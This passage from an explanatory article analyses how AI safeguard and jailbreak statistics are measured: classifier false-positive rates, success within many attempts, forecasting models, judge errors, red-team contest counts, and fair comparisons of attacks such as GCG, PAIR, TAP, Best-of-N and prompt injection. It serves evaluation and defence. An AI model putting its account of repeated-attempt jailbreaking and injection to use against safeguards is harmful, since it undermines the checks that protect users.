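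They also ran the same classifiers on sets with more chemistry:

| Requests | Share that the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| Random conversations from the chat website | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
| Users' conversations about chemistry, from the public collection WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

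The first and third figures count only refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. The classifiers blocked advanced chemistry questions almost 70 times as often as ordinary conversations, so the 0.38% would have been a poor guide to how often they would block a chemist's questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless questions while stopping the same share of attacks.

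The 0.38% also comes from a different system than the one behind the paper's best-known result, which is that no one found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works on nearly all harmful requests in a field) in more than 3,000 hours. The participants attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of the website's traffic. An improved version that, like the prototype, also covered biological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. It stopped more attacks than the prototype did when tested on a sample of the participants' attacks, but they never had the chance to design attacks against it.

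Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a refusal rate of 0.05% in a later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran a new system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded the queries the system would have refused without affecting users. They compare this rate with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell by 87%.

However, the earlier rate was a share of conversations and the later one is a share of queries. If a conversation counts as refused whenever the system blocks any of its queries, and conversations average eight queries, then blocking 0.05% of queries could mean refusing about 0.4% of conversations, which would be no improvement. The classifiers also covered different weapons and had different thresholds.

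Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison in the same paper. They rebuilt the older design and found that it refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system refused 0.05%, about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed far more computing power, and testers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

### How many blocked requests were harmless

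None of these production figures shows how many refusals were mistakes, because real traffic includes harmful requests that a filter should block. But the 0.05% figure does mean that the system wrongly refused at most one query in 2,000, even if every refusal was a mistake.

What counts as a mistake is also debatable. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally released the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because harmful and beneficial research can look the same. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The filters also had a safety margin, so they blocked requests that were very likely harmless. When a student's question about cells fell inside that margin, the filter worked as its designers intended but still blocked a harmless question.

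Even when everyone agrees on which requests are harmful, "the share of mistakes" can mean either the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks or the share of blocked requests that were harmless. Both rates have the number of blocked harmless requests as their numerator, but their denominators differ, and the rates can be very far apart when harmful requests are rare.

For example, suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

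| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Allowed | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocks one harmless request in 200, but 4,995 of its 5,945 blocks, or 84%, are of harmless requests. A developer who called it 99.5% reliable on harmless requests and a user who said most of its blocks are wrong would both be right.

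The 84% depends on how common harmful requests are, even if the filter stays the same. If one request in 100 were harmful, 34% of blocks would fall on harmless requests, and if one in 10,000 were, 98% would. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, only about 0.5% of blocks would be mistakes, so the filter would look far more precise than it would be in use. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, developers would have to cut the share of harmless requests the filter blocks from 0.5% to about 0.095% for even half of its blocks to be correct.

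Developers can blur the same distinction when they report improvements. In August 2026 Anthropic said that an update had reduced Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks, the cases in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, applies the 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first description includes fallbacks for research that Anthropic still wants to block, while the second covers only some of the requests that it wants to allow.

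The September announcement also describes a 60% reduction for cybersecurity in two ways. It says that the new filters block 60% fewer false positives and, elsewhere, that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the per-session figure and says the reduction addresses a major complaint from developers, some of whom had wanted to rely less on Claude because of the interruptions.

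These two reductions would normally differ. In the example, blocking 60% fewer harmless requests would cut wrong blocks from 4,995 to 1,998. If the 950 correct blocks stayed the same, total blocks would fall by only about 50%, and 68% of those remaining would still be wrong. Both could fall by 60% only if almost all the original blocks were mistakes or the filters also stopped blocking things they once blocked on purpose. Anthropic did stop blocking one such thing, as it now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Part of the fall in interventions therefore came from a new rule about what to allow, and would have occurred even if the filters had not improved at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

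## Counting attempts or counting goals

The formula that converted a filter's rate per request into a rate per session also applies to attackers, who can usually try again after a failure. If every goal gets the same number of attempts, k, the share of goals reached is never lower than the share of attempts that worked, and it is often many times higher. The gap depends on k and on how unevenly the successes are spread across the goals.

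### Success within k attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a goal has the same chance p of working, independently of the others. One attempt fails with a chance of 1 − p, two in a row fail with a chance of (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds unless all k attempts fail, so:

success within k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt, 60% of the time with 90, and 98% of the time with 392. The figure of 392 comes from the mismatched comparison of two attacks mentioned earlier, in which researchers sampled eight responses under each of 49 model settings (8 × 49). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that anyone can raise such a rate just by sampling more responses, as long as the model's answers vary.

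For small budgets, the result is close to k × p. For example, ten attempts at 1% each give 9.6%. The curve flattens as the budget grows because it cannot pass 100%.

The formula describes a single goal, but a test has many, and some are harder than others. If goal i has its own chance pᵢ, the rate for the whole test is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all the goals. Putting the average chance into the formula instead overstates this rate whenever k is greater than 1 and the goals differ in difficulty.

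Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%. But the success rate within 90 attempts is 42%, rather than the 60% it would be if every goal had a 1% chance per attempt. Within 392 attempts, it is 50% rather than 98%.

The share of goals broken rises more slowly because a repeat success against the same goal counts as another successful attempt but not as another broken goal. Easy goals break early, and later successes against them are repeats. The goals that remain unbroken after many attempts are mostly hard ones, so each further attempt is less likely to break a new goal.

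### One coding test in two units

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the per-attempt and per-goal rates for the same runs. In its coding test, Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, used indirect prompt injection to try to mislead a programming agent in 40 scenarios, each counted as one goal. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 in total.

The table shows the results without the safeguards that Anthropic also tested. "With thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted. The last column uses the simple formula, which assumes that every scenario has the same chance per attempt.

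| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected if all scenarios were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 19 |
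| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.29% | 6 of 40 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with thinking | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |

With thinking, Opus 5 failed on about 45 of the 8,000 attempts. Spread at random across all the scenarios, these failures would have reached about 27 of them, but they fell in only 13, or about three and a half per broken scenario. Opus 4.8 without thinking failed about 1,395 times, yet in two scenarios it never failed in 200 attempts. If those two had been as easy to break as the average scenario, 200 attempts without a failure would have been practically impossible, so they must have been much harder to break.

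The choice of unit changes how large an improvement looks. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, both with thinking, the share of successful attempts fell by 92%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only 43%. Most of the improvement came from attacks succeeding less often in scenarios that could still be broken.

Successes were even more concentrated when the agents operated a computer through its screen. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and against Opus 5 with thinking, 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios were equally difficult, we would expect those successes to be spread across about nine of them. For Opus 4.8, whether thinking appears to help depends on whether we count attempts or scenarios. More attempts succeeded with thinking than without (7.14% against 6.21%), but in fewer scenarios (7 of 14 against 9).

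A third test placed attacks in 129 web-browsing environments, with ten attempts at each. Opus 5 with thinking failed on 3.70% of attempts, about four times the rate of Sonnet 5 (0.93%). But the two models failed at least once in a similar number of environments, 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. In those environments, Opus 5 failed on average more than four times in ten attempts, while Sonnet 5 usually failed once or twice.

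Small differences in these counts mean little, because 13 of 40 scenarios is compatible with a true share of about 20% to 48% of similar scenarios. The rate per attempt is also less precise than thousands of attempts would normally make it, because the attempts come from a few scenarios, as with the repeated cybersecurity tasks. If Anthropic had happened to replace the one computer-use scenario in which an attempt succeeded with one in which every attempt failed, Opus 5's rate there would have been 0% instead of 0.54%.

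Shade's attempts are also not independent draws with a fixed chance of success. Gray Swan trained the tool on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it against the new models. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually do not know the system they face and risk detection with every try. The last column of the table is therefore a baseline for judging how uneven the scenarios were, and it cannot predict Shade's results with more attempts.

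The right unit also depends on how an attacker gets many attempts. An attacker who wants one company's files has to keep trying at one goal, so the relevant figure is the rate of success within k attempts. An attacker who hides an instruction in a public web page gets a single attempt on every agent that reads it. At a success rate of 0.56% per agent, the attack would succeed against about 56 of 10,000 agents. But that rate is an average over scenarios. An attack like those in the 27 scenarios where every attempt failed might succeed against no agents, while one like those in the other 13 would succeed against about 170.

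### How success grows with the budget

Some evaluators publish rates for several attempt limits, which shows how quickly attackers' success rises with repeated attempts. In November 2025, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

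The simple formula assumes that each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success on every goal, which gives a success rate of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The first estimate is slightly too high and the second is far too high. Ten attempts failed on two thirds of the goals, and 90 more succeeded on fewer than half of those. For these harder goals, that corresponds to a chance of about 0.65% per attempt, a seventh of the original rate.

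An agent based on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same slowdown. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card that, when the agent operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. If all scenarios had been equally difficult to attack, that rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. Anthropic later used 14 scenarios for Opus 5, and 78.6% matches 11 of 14, so the agent probably resisted every attempt in three scenarios.

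The simple formula works better when both the chance of a successful attack and the number of attempts are small, because few successes then repeat one already achieved against the same goal. In the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, while the formula gives 3.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 3.1% of single attempts, the formula gives 38% within 15 attempts, almost double the measured 20.0%.

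The rate for one attempt can also stay the same while success within k attempts changes a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this with Llama 2 7B and 13B and 100 harmful requests from an older test set. They tried 49 combinations of temperature and other settings that affect randomness, and sampled 49 responses to every request under each combination, without adding any attack.

The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. The researchers found that this was because randomness affected requests differently. Many requests that had usually worked became less likely to work, while others went from almost no chance of working to a small one, so the average chance hardly changed.

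An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always answers a given request the same way, and that 20 of 100 requests always succeed while the other 80 always fail. The success rate is then 20% whether each request gets one attempt or 49. At a higher temperature, suppose the 20 requests succeed on 80% of attempts and the other 80 succeed on 5%. The average success rate for one attempt is still 20%, but about 94% of requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

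A developer who samples one response per request would see no difference between those two temperatures. The original study concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, but Chouldechova and colleagues attribute most of the increase to combining random settings with a rule that counts any success among many samples.

### Predicting success at larger budgets

Testers who keep the results of every attempt can calculate success within any smaller budget without running the test again. If c of n stored attempts at a goal worked, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is:

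1 − (number of ways to choose k from the n − c failures) ÷ (number of ways to choose k from all n attempts)

With three successes in 200 attempts, for example, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 14.3%. Chen and colleagues introduced this formula in 2021 to test models that write computer programs. It requires attempts that differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that 100 stored attempts in one of their own tests were effectively one attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's settings supplied any randomness.

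The formula also works only for up to n attempts, so predicting success within 10,000 attempts from data on 100 requires an assumption about the goals that no attempt has achieved yet, and researchers have proposed several.

#### The power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that makes small random changes to a request until one version works. They found that success within k followed a simple curve:

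−log(success within k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b come from the data. When success is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of goals still unbroken, so that share falls as a power of k. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the unbroken share.

The power law comes from combining goals that have different chances of being broken per attempt. For a single goal with a fixed chance, the probability that it is still unbroken falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. After k attempts, the goals still unbroken are mostly those with a chance below about 1 ÷ k. If the share of goals with a chance below any small number x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share falls roughly as k^(−b).

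The curve is easy to fit, but b varies widely with the attack, the model and the judge, and nobody knows it in advance. The approximation for the unbroken share is also inaccurate at small budgets, where it can exceed 100%.

#### The Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the individual goals instead of the curve. They assume that each goal's chance of success per attempt follows a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, that set its shape. A smaller α means that more goals have a chance close to zero.

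Their method makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes. It then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely and projects the unbroken share to a larger budget N:

unbroken share after N = unbroken share after n × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, if 40% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. This decline follows a power law with exponent α, so the Beta distribution explains the earlier curve and gives a way to estimate its exponent from few attempts.

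Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive estimate was off by an average of 12.04 points.

The naive estimate treats each goal's observed success rate as its true chance of success on each attempt, so a goal with no successes in 100 attempts is assigned a chance of zero. But a goal with a true chance of 1% has a 37% probability of no successes in 100 attempts, and would almost certainly have at least one in 1,000. For one combination of attack, model and judge, the measured rate at 1,000 attempts was 88.0%, compared with estimates of 65.4% from the naive method and 88.9% from the Beta method.

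The Beta method's worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues also used the method to predict how many attempts would be needed to break 95% of the goals. The predictions for three combinations were 466, 382 and 197, and the measured values were 484, 320 and 223. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted parameters describe a particular set of requests as well as an attack, a model and a judge, so a company cannot apply the α from a public test set to attacks on its own product.

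#### Goals that never break

Under a Beta distribution every goal breaks eventually, because none has a chance of exactly zero. That is implausible for some goals, such as extracting classified information that the model never learned. One remedy is to add a point mass at zero, meaning that a share z of the goals has no chance at all:

success within k = (1 − z) × (success within k among breakable goals)

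The rate then levels off at 1 − z instead of approaching 100%. The figures for Opus 4.5 show how much this assumption can matter. The middle column below gives the measured values, and the other two extend them under different assumptions. In one, a third of the goals are unbreakable and each attempt at the rest has a 7% chance of success. In the other, the unbroken share keeps falling by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts, as it did between 10 and 100.

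| Attempts per goal | One third unbreakable | Measured | Constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | does not apply |
| 10 | 34.4% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 66.6% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | not measured | 79.4% |

Both assumptions roughly fit the measurements at 10 and 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, their predictions differ by almost 13 points, and the gap keeps growing because one assumption implies no further successes while the other implies that attempts will eventually succeed on nearly every goal.

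More attempts can narrow the range but cannot prove that the chance of success is zero. If 200 attempts at a goal all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be about 1.5%. If a fit based on few attempts places such goals in the unbreakable group, its forecast levels off too early. The point mass is most convincing when testers have independent reason to think a goal is impossible, for example because the agent lacks a tool it would need.

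#### A challenge to the power law

In September 2026, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenged the power law. Biroli ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests and measured the exponent as the number of attempts increased. Under a power law, the exponent should be constant, but it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at budgets between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of leveling off.

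The paper proposes that the logarithms of the chances follow a bell curve. Extremely small chances are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the hardest goals are broken after fewer attempts. Fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, this method predicted the share of goals still unbroken after 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2 for both AI models that Biroli tested in this way. The Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. Across three ways of judging the responses, a plain power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20.

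Such factors matter more when more goals remain unbroken. On the smaller model, the Beta method was just as accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, fewer than one request in 1,000 was still unbroken, so a factor of two would change success within k by less than 0.1 points. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after all 10,000 attempts, so a factor of two would change success within k by about ten points. Biroli records the chances of breaking those 43 as too small to measure, but does not treat the requests as unbreakable.

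The new model also needs many samples to fit. Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 altered versions of a request, or 30,000 per request, which is three times the number of attempts that the model then made predictions for. The evidence for the model comes from open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of it concerns an attack that adds random noise to a language model's internal input, which outsiders cannot do to a commercial chatbot. For now, the Beta method is more practical for predicting results at up to about ten times the number of attempts made. Feng and colleagues have tested it in that range, including on the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini.

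The number of goals also limits all these curves. Once only the hardest request in a set is unbroken, the curve depends on that request alone, and the unbroken share starts to fall exponentially. Biroli argues that this explains a change of pattern that other researchers had reported at large budgets and interpreted as a property of the models. In a test with 40 scenarios, the last unbroken scenario accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

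These methods all assume that the thousandth attempt at a goal is as likely to succeed as the first, so they don't cover attackers who learn from their failures. A skilled person may succeed more often than the forecast predicts, and the forecast becomes irrelevant if the developer notices the first hundred attempts and blocks the account.

### False positives accumulate too

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of failed attempts, independently each time, then the probability that it marks an unbroken goal as broken within k attempts is:

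1 − (1 − f)^k

The judge with a 1% error rate in the earlier example would mark 63% of unbroken goals as broken after 100 attempts, and 87% after 200.

Missed successes, by contrast, distort counts of goals less than counts of attempts, because the judge has to miss every success against a goal to misclassify it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the judge misses one success in five, the reported rate per attempt falls from 1% to 0.8%, but the reported chance of at least one success in 392 attempts falls only from 98% to 96%. A judge good enough for counting attempts may therefore be far too lenient for counting goals, even if its two kinds of error are equally common.

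Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times, at a common temperature setting of 0.8. The share of requests that received at least one unsafe answer depended heavily on the judge. It was 50% with a language model given detailed scoring instructions, 80% with a trained classifier, and 100% with a rule that looks for refusal phrases. One of the researchers also read through answers and informally estimated the share at about 42%.

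The 100% means only that every request had at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these answers were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. An error rate of 4% per answer would mark about 98% of the requests as successes. In a test with one answer per request, the same error rate would produce only two false successes out of 50 on average, and none about 13% of the time, so testers could easily overlook the problem.

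Without the strictest judge's error rate, nobody can tell how much of its 50% also comes from accumulated mistakes. The informal reading suggests that most of it does not.

In Biroli's experiment, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of the responses as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check of flagged responses from one model, people judged only 14% of those flagged by the first judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. If the 14% holds for all the responses, the first judge wrongly flagged about 3.8% of everything it read. If such errors were spread evenly across requests, they alone would make 98% of requests appear to produce an unsafe response at least once in 100 attempts.

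Testers can often limit the problem for agents by using a program to check whether the harmful action took place, such as whether the agent sent the file. Anthropic did this in its browser test. If the harm is in the text itself, people can review the flagged responses, since one confirmed success is enough to count the goal as achieved.

Another method is to have a separate model choose the most promising of the k responses and have the judge evaluate only that one. The judge then has only one chance to err, although the selection may favor the kind of response the judge gets wrong. The study with 392 chances per request used this method. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the two procedures and found that the rate was only modestly lower than when the judge evaluated every response, so either the selection gave limited protection or there were few errors to remove.

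### Counting people

A report can also group attempts by the person who made them. Between November 16 and 27, 2026, Gray Swan held a public contest in which people tried to break AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) worked. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once.

Participants averaged about 1,260 attempts each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success regardless of who made it, 94% of the people who made just 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once. But 74% of all participants never succeeded, while the rest succeeded 133 times on average. Either many of those who never succeeded made very few attempts, or they were much less skilled than the others. The totals are not enough to determine which explanation matters more.

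The 2.8% is also a rate per message, because Gray Swan counts each message from a user as an attempt. A participant who needs ten messages to talk a model into unsafe behavior adds nine failures and one success. If the contest counted conversations instead, the same exchange would be a single successful attempt. Contests that use different units can therefore report very different rates for equally effective attackers.

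The average also depends on which models participants chose to attack. Across 24 of the models, the rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If participants had sent more of their messages to the more vulnerable models, the overall rate would have risen without any change in the models or in participants' skill.

The number of participants can mean everyone who registered or only those who took part. In a smaller contest described in HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, 504 people registered but only 217 were active. The final challenge was completed by 34.1% of active participants, or 74 people, who made up 15% of those registered. The same ambiguity may affect Gray Swan's 26%. If a quarter of the 4,508 participants had signed up without sending a message, the success rate among the rest would be 35%.

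## Comparing attacks and models tested with different numbers of attempts

If an attack counts as successful when any of its k attempts succeeds, its success rate never falls as k grows. Researchers can therefore make an attack look stronger, or a model more vulnerable, by allowing more attempts. Published comparisons sometimes set a rate measured with hundreds of attempts allowed beside a rate measured with only one.

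### Attacks with unequal budgets

The comparison of 392 chances with one comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Their attack, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's randomness. It succeeded on 89% of requests. The other attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string step by step. It succeeded on 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

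Chouldechova and colleagues used the paper's description to work out what each figure counted. GCG ran 500 steps on each request, and the model then wrote one response to the final version. Generation exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked one for the judge. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response is unsafe, while the 89% roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 is. If every response had the same chance of being unsafe, a 0.56% chance would be enough to produce the 89%.

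Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that uses 392 of the 500 strings GCG produces as it runs and counts a request as broken if any of them works. Testers could also allow generation exploitation only one response. In Chouldechova and colleagues' repeat of the experiment, generation exploitation had a one-attempt rate of about 20%, below GCG's 31%, although the repeat may not match the original comparison in every detail.

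Sending an unmodified request many times can succeed almost as often as a jailbreak attack. In their large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues allowed each attack about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one response judged unsafe for 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% (±4 points) for the best of their 17 attacks on that model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses.

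The 83% is probably inflated, since many of the 160 requests were harmless or borderline. But Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with 50 plainly harmful requests. When scored by their judge with detailed instructions, the best of eight attacks on Llama 2 7B worked on 30% of the requests, while sending each unmodified request 100 times worked on 50%. None of the attacks drew more than 25 responses per request. Both groups recommend that anyone who tests an attack with many attempts also report the success rate of the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts.

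Unequal budgets can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which places the request inside a fictional scenario, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. They then changed the budgets and compared the two again:

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) |
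| Revised budgets | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The rewriting attack had fewer responses, and it also lost four of its five searches, each of which had its own starting point. If each search independently had a 16% chance of success on every request, five searches would succeed on 58% of requests, close to the original 64%. Losing four searches could therefore explain most of the fall, but the experiment cannot show whether the lost responses or the lost starting points mattered more. Running five searches of one round each would help to separate the two, because it would keep all the starting points and still allow only five responses. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each version only once, on 50 requests, and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

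### Models at one attempt and at fifteen

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives attack success rates for two budgets on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which reuses attacks that had worked on several models:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
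| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Sol's rate is about 15 times Opus 5's for one attempt and 10 times Opus 5's within 15 attempts. The first ratio is imprecise because the 0.2% is rounded. The unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would put the ratio between about 12 and 21, still above the ratio of 10 within 15 attempts.

The ratio usually shrinks as the budget grows because the weaker model runs out of goals it hasn't already failed on sooner than the stronger one does. If attackers kept going until both models had failed on every goal, the ratio would be 1. With more attempts, Opus 5's lead over Sol grew from 2.9 to 18 percentage points, even though it narrowed when measured as a ratio.

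A careless reader could also compare Sol's 20.0% within 15 attempts with Opus 5's 0.2% for one attempt and conclude that Sol was 100 times as vulnerable. To avoid this mistake, readers need to know the number of attempts for each rate. The Decoder, for example, wrote that rivals of Claude Opus 4.5 had rates as high as 92% on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. That is about one and a half times the rate for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts (63%), but almost 20 times its rate for one attempt (4.7%).

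Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts can sometimes still be compared. Anthropic points out that a single attempt on Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5 did (2.0%). Since extra attempts cannot lower either rate, Sol is more vulnerable at every number of attempts from one to 15, with a rate of at least 3.1% compared with at most 2.0% for Opus 5.

The same reasoning works whenever the side with fewer attempts has the higher rate. If the side with more attempts has the higher rate, as generation exploitation did, the comparison doesn't show which side would have the higher rate with equal attempts. Even a sound comparison applies only to numbers of attempts between the two tested, so it can't show which model would do better against 1,000 attempts. It also requires the same attacks, scenarios and judge for both sides, so these scores can't be compared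 with those on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark.

Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any safeguards should have lowered Sol's rate, so they are unlikely to explain why it was higher. The most robust model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

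### The same number of calls for every attack

One remedy is to give every attack the same budget. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 attacks in *Fair ASR*, measuring the budget in target calls. Each response from the model under attack counts as one call, even if it is a refusal, is used only to prepare the attack, or is requested in a batch with others. Testing stops at the first success or when the budget runs out.

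He and colleagues chose target calls as the unit because every attack that works from outside a model needs them and testers can count them directly. Providers also limit these calls, for instance by suspending accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

For four of the attacks, the table shows the share of 100 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, averaged over five models. Best-of-N makes random changes to the request, while the other three use a second language model, the attacker model, to rewrite it.

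| Target calls per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

TAP beats Best-of-N at five calls, ties with it at 30 and loses at 100. On one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of requests, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls and trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100. Giving both attacks the same number of calls makes the comparison fair at that number, but researchers can still choose a number that favors their own attack. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve.

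ReNeLLM leads at every limit from five to 100 calls, because its rate within five calls is higher than any of the other three attacks reached within 100. But its lead may depend on the models being attacked. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReNeLLM and TAP were almost level within 20 calls, at 35.3% and 35.0%. He et al. used a different judge for those three models, which may also have affected the result.

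### Changing the score instead of the budget

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, let attacks keep different budgets but deduct points for extra calls, since each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores:

1 − 0.2 × (K ÷ N)²

K is the number of calls made after the first, and N is the maximum number allowed after the first. An attack that succeeds on its first call scores 1, while one that succeeds only on its last allowed call scores 0.8. The discounted success rate is the average score over all requests.

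Menon and Cheng compared PAIR, with a budget of 20 rounds, to PAP, a persuasion attack that makes only one call. On Mistral 7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and PAP on 25%. The discount reduced PAIR's score to 24.8%, just below PAP's. This reversal depends on the value of 0.2 that Menon and Cheng chose for the formula. With 0.19, PAIR would have scored 25.1% and stayed ahead.

PAIR's discounted score was exactly 80% of its original score on all three models tested. Every run used all 20 rounds, so the discount does not measure how quickly PAIR could have succeeded. The formula also seems to measure each attack against its own maximum. PAIR lost 20% of its score for using 20 rounds, while GCG lost only 15% to 16% with a budget of 250 steps. A penalty meant to reflect effort should not be smaller for the longer search.

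On a third model, Zephyr 7B, the ranking of PAP and PAIR before the discount depends on which requests are in the denominator. PAP scored 60.82% and PAIR 60.00%, but Menon and Cheng had excluded requests for which PAP repeatedly failed to produce any text. PAP's score matches 59 successes out of 97 requests. If the three missing requests counted as failures, PAP would score 59%, below PAIR.

Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the discounted rate alongside the ordinary one. The number of calls, which He and colleagues report, would be easier to interpret and would let readers decide how much the extra calls matter. On Llama 3.1 8B with a budget of 100, TAP used an average of 16.2 calls per request and Best-of-N used 27.4, although Best-of-N succeeded on more requests.

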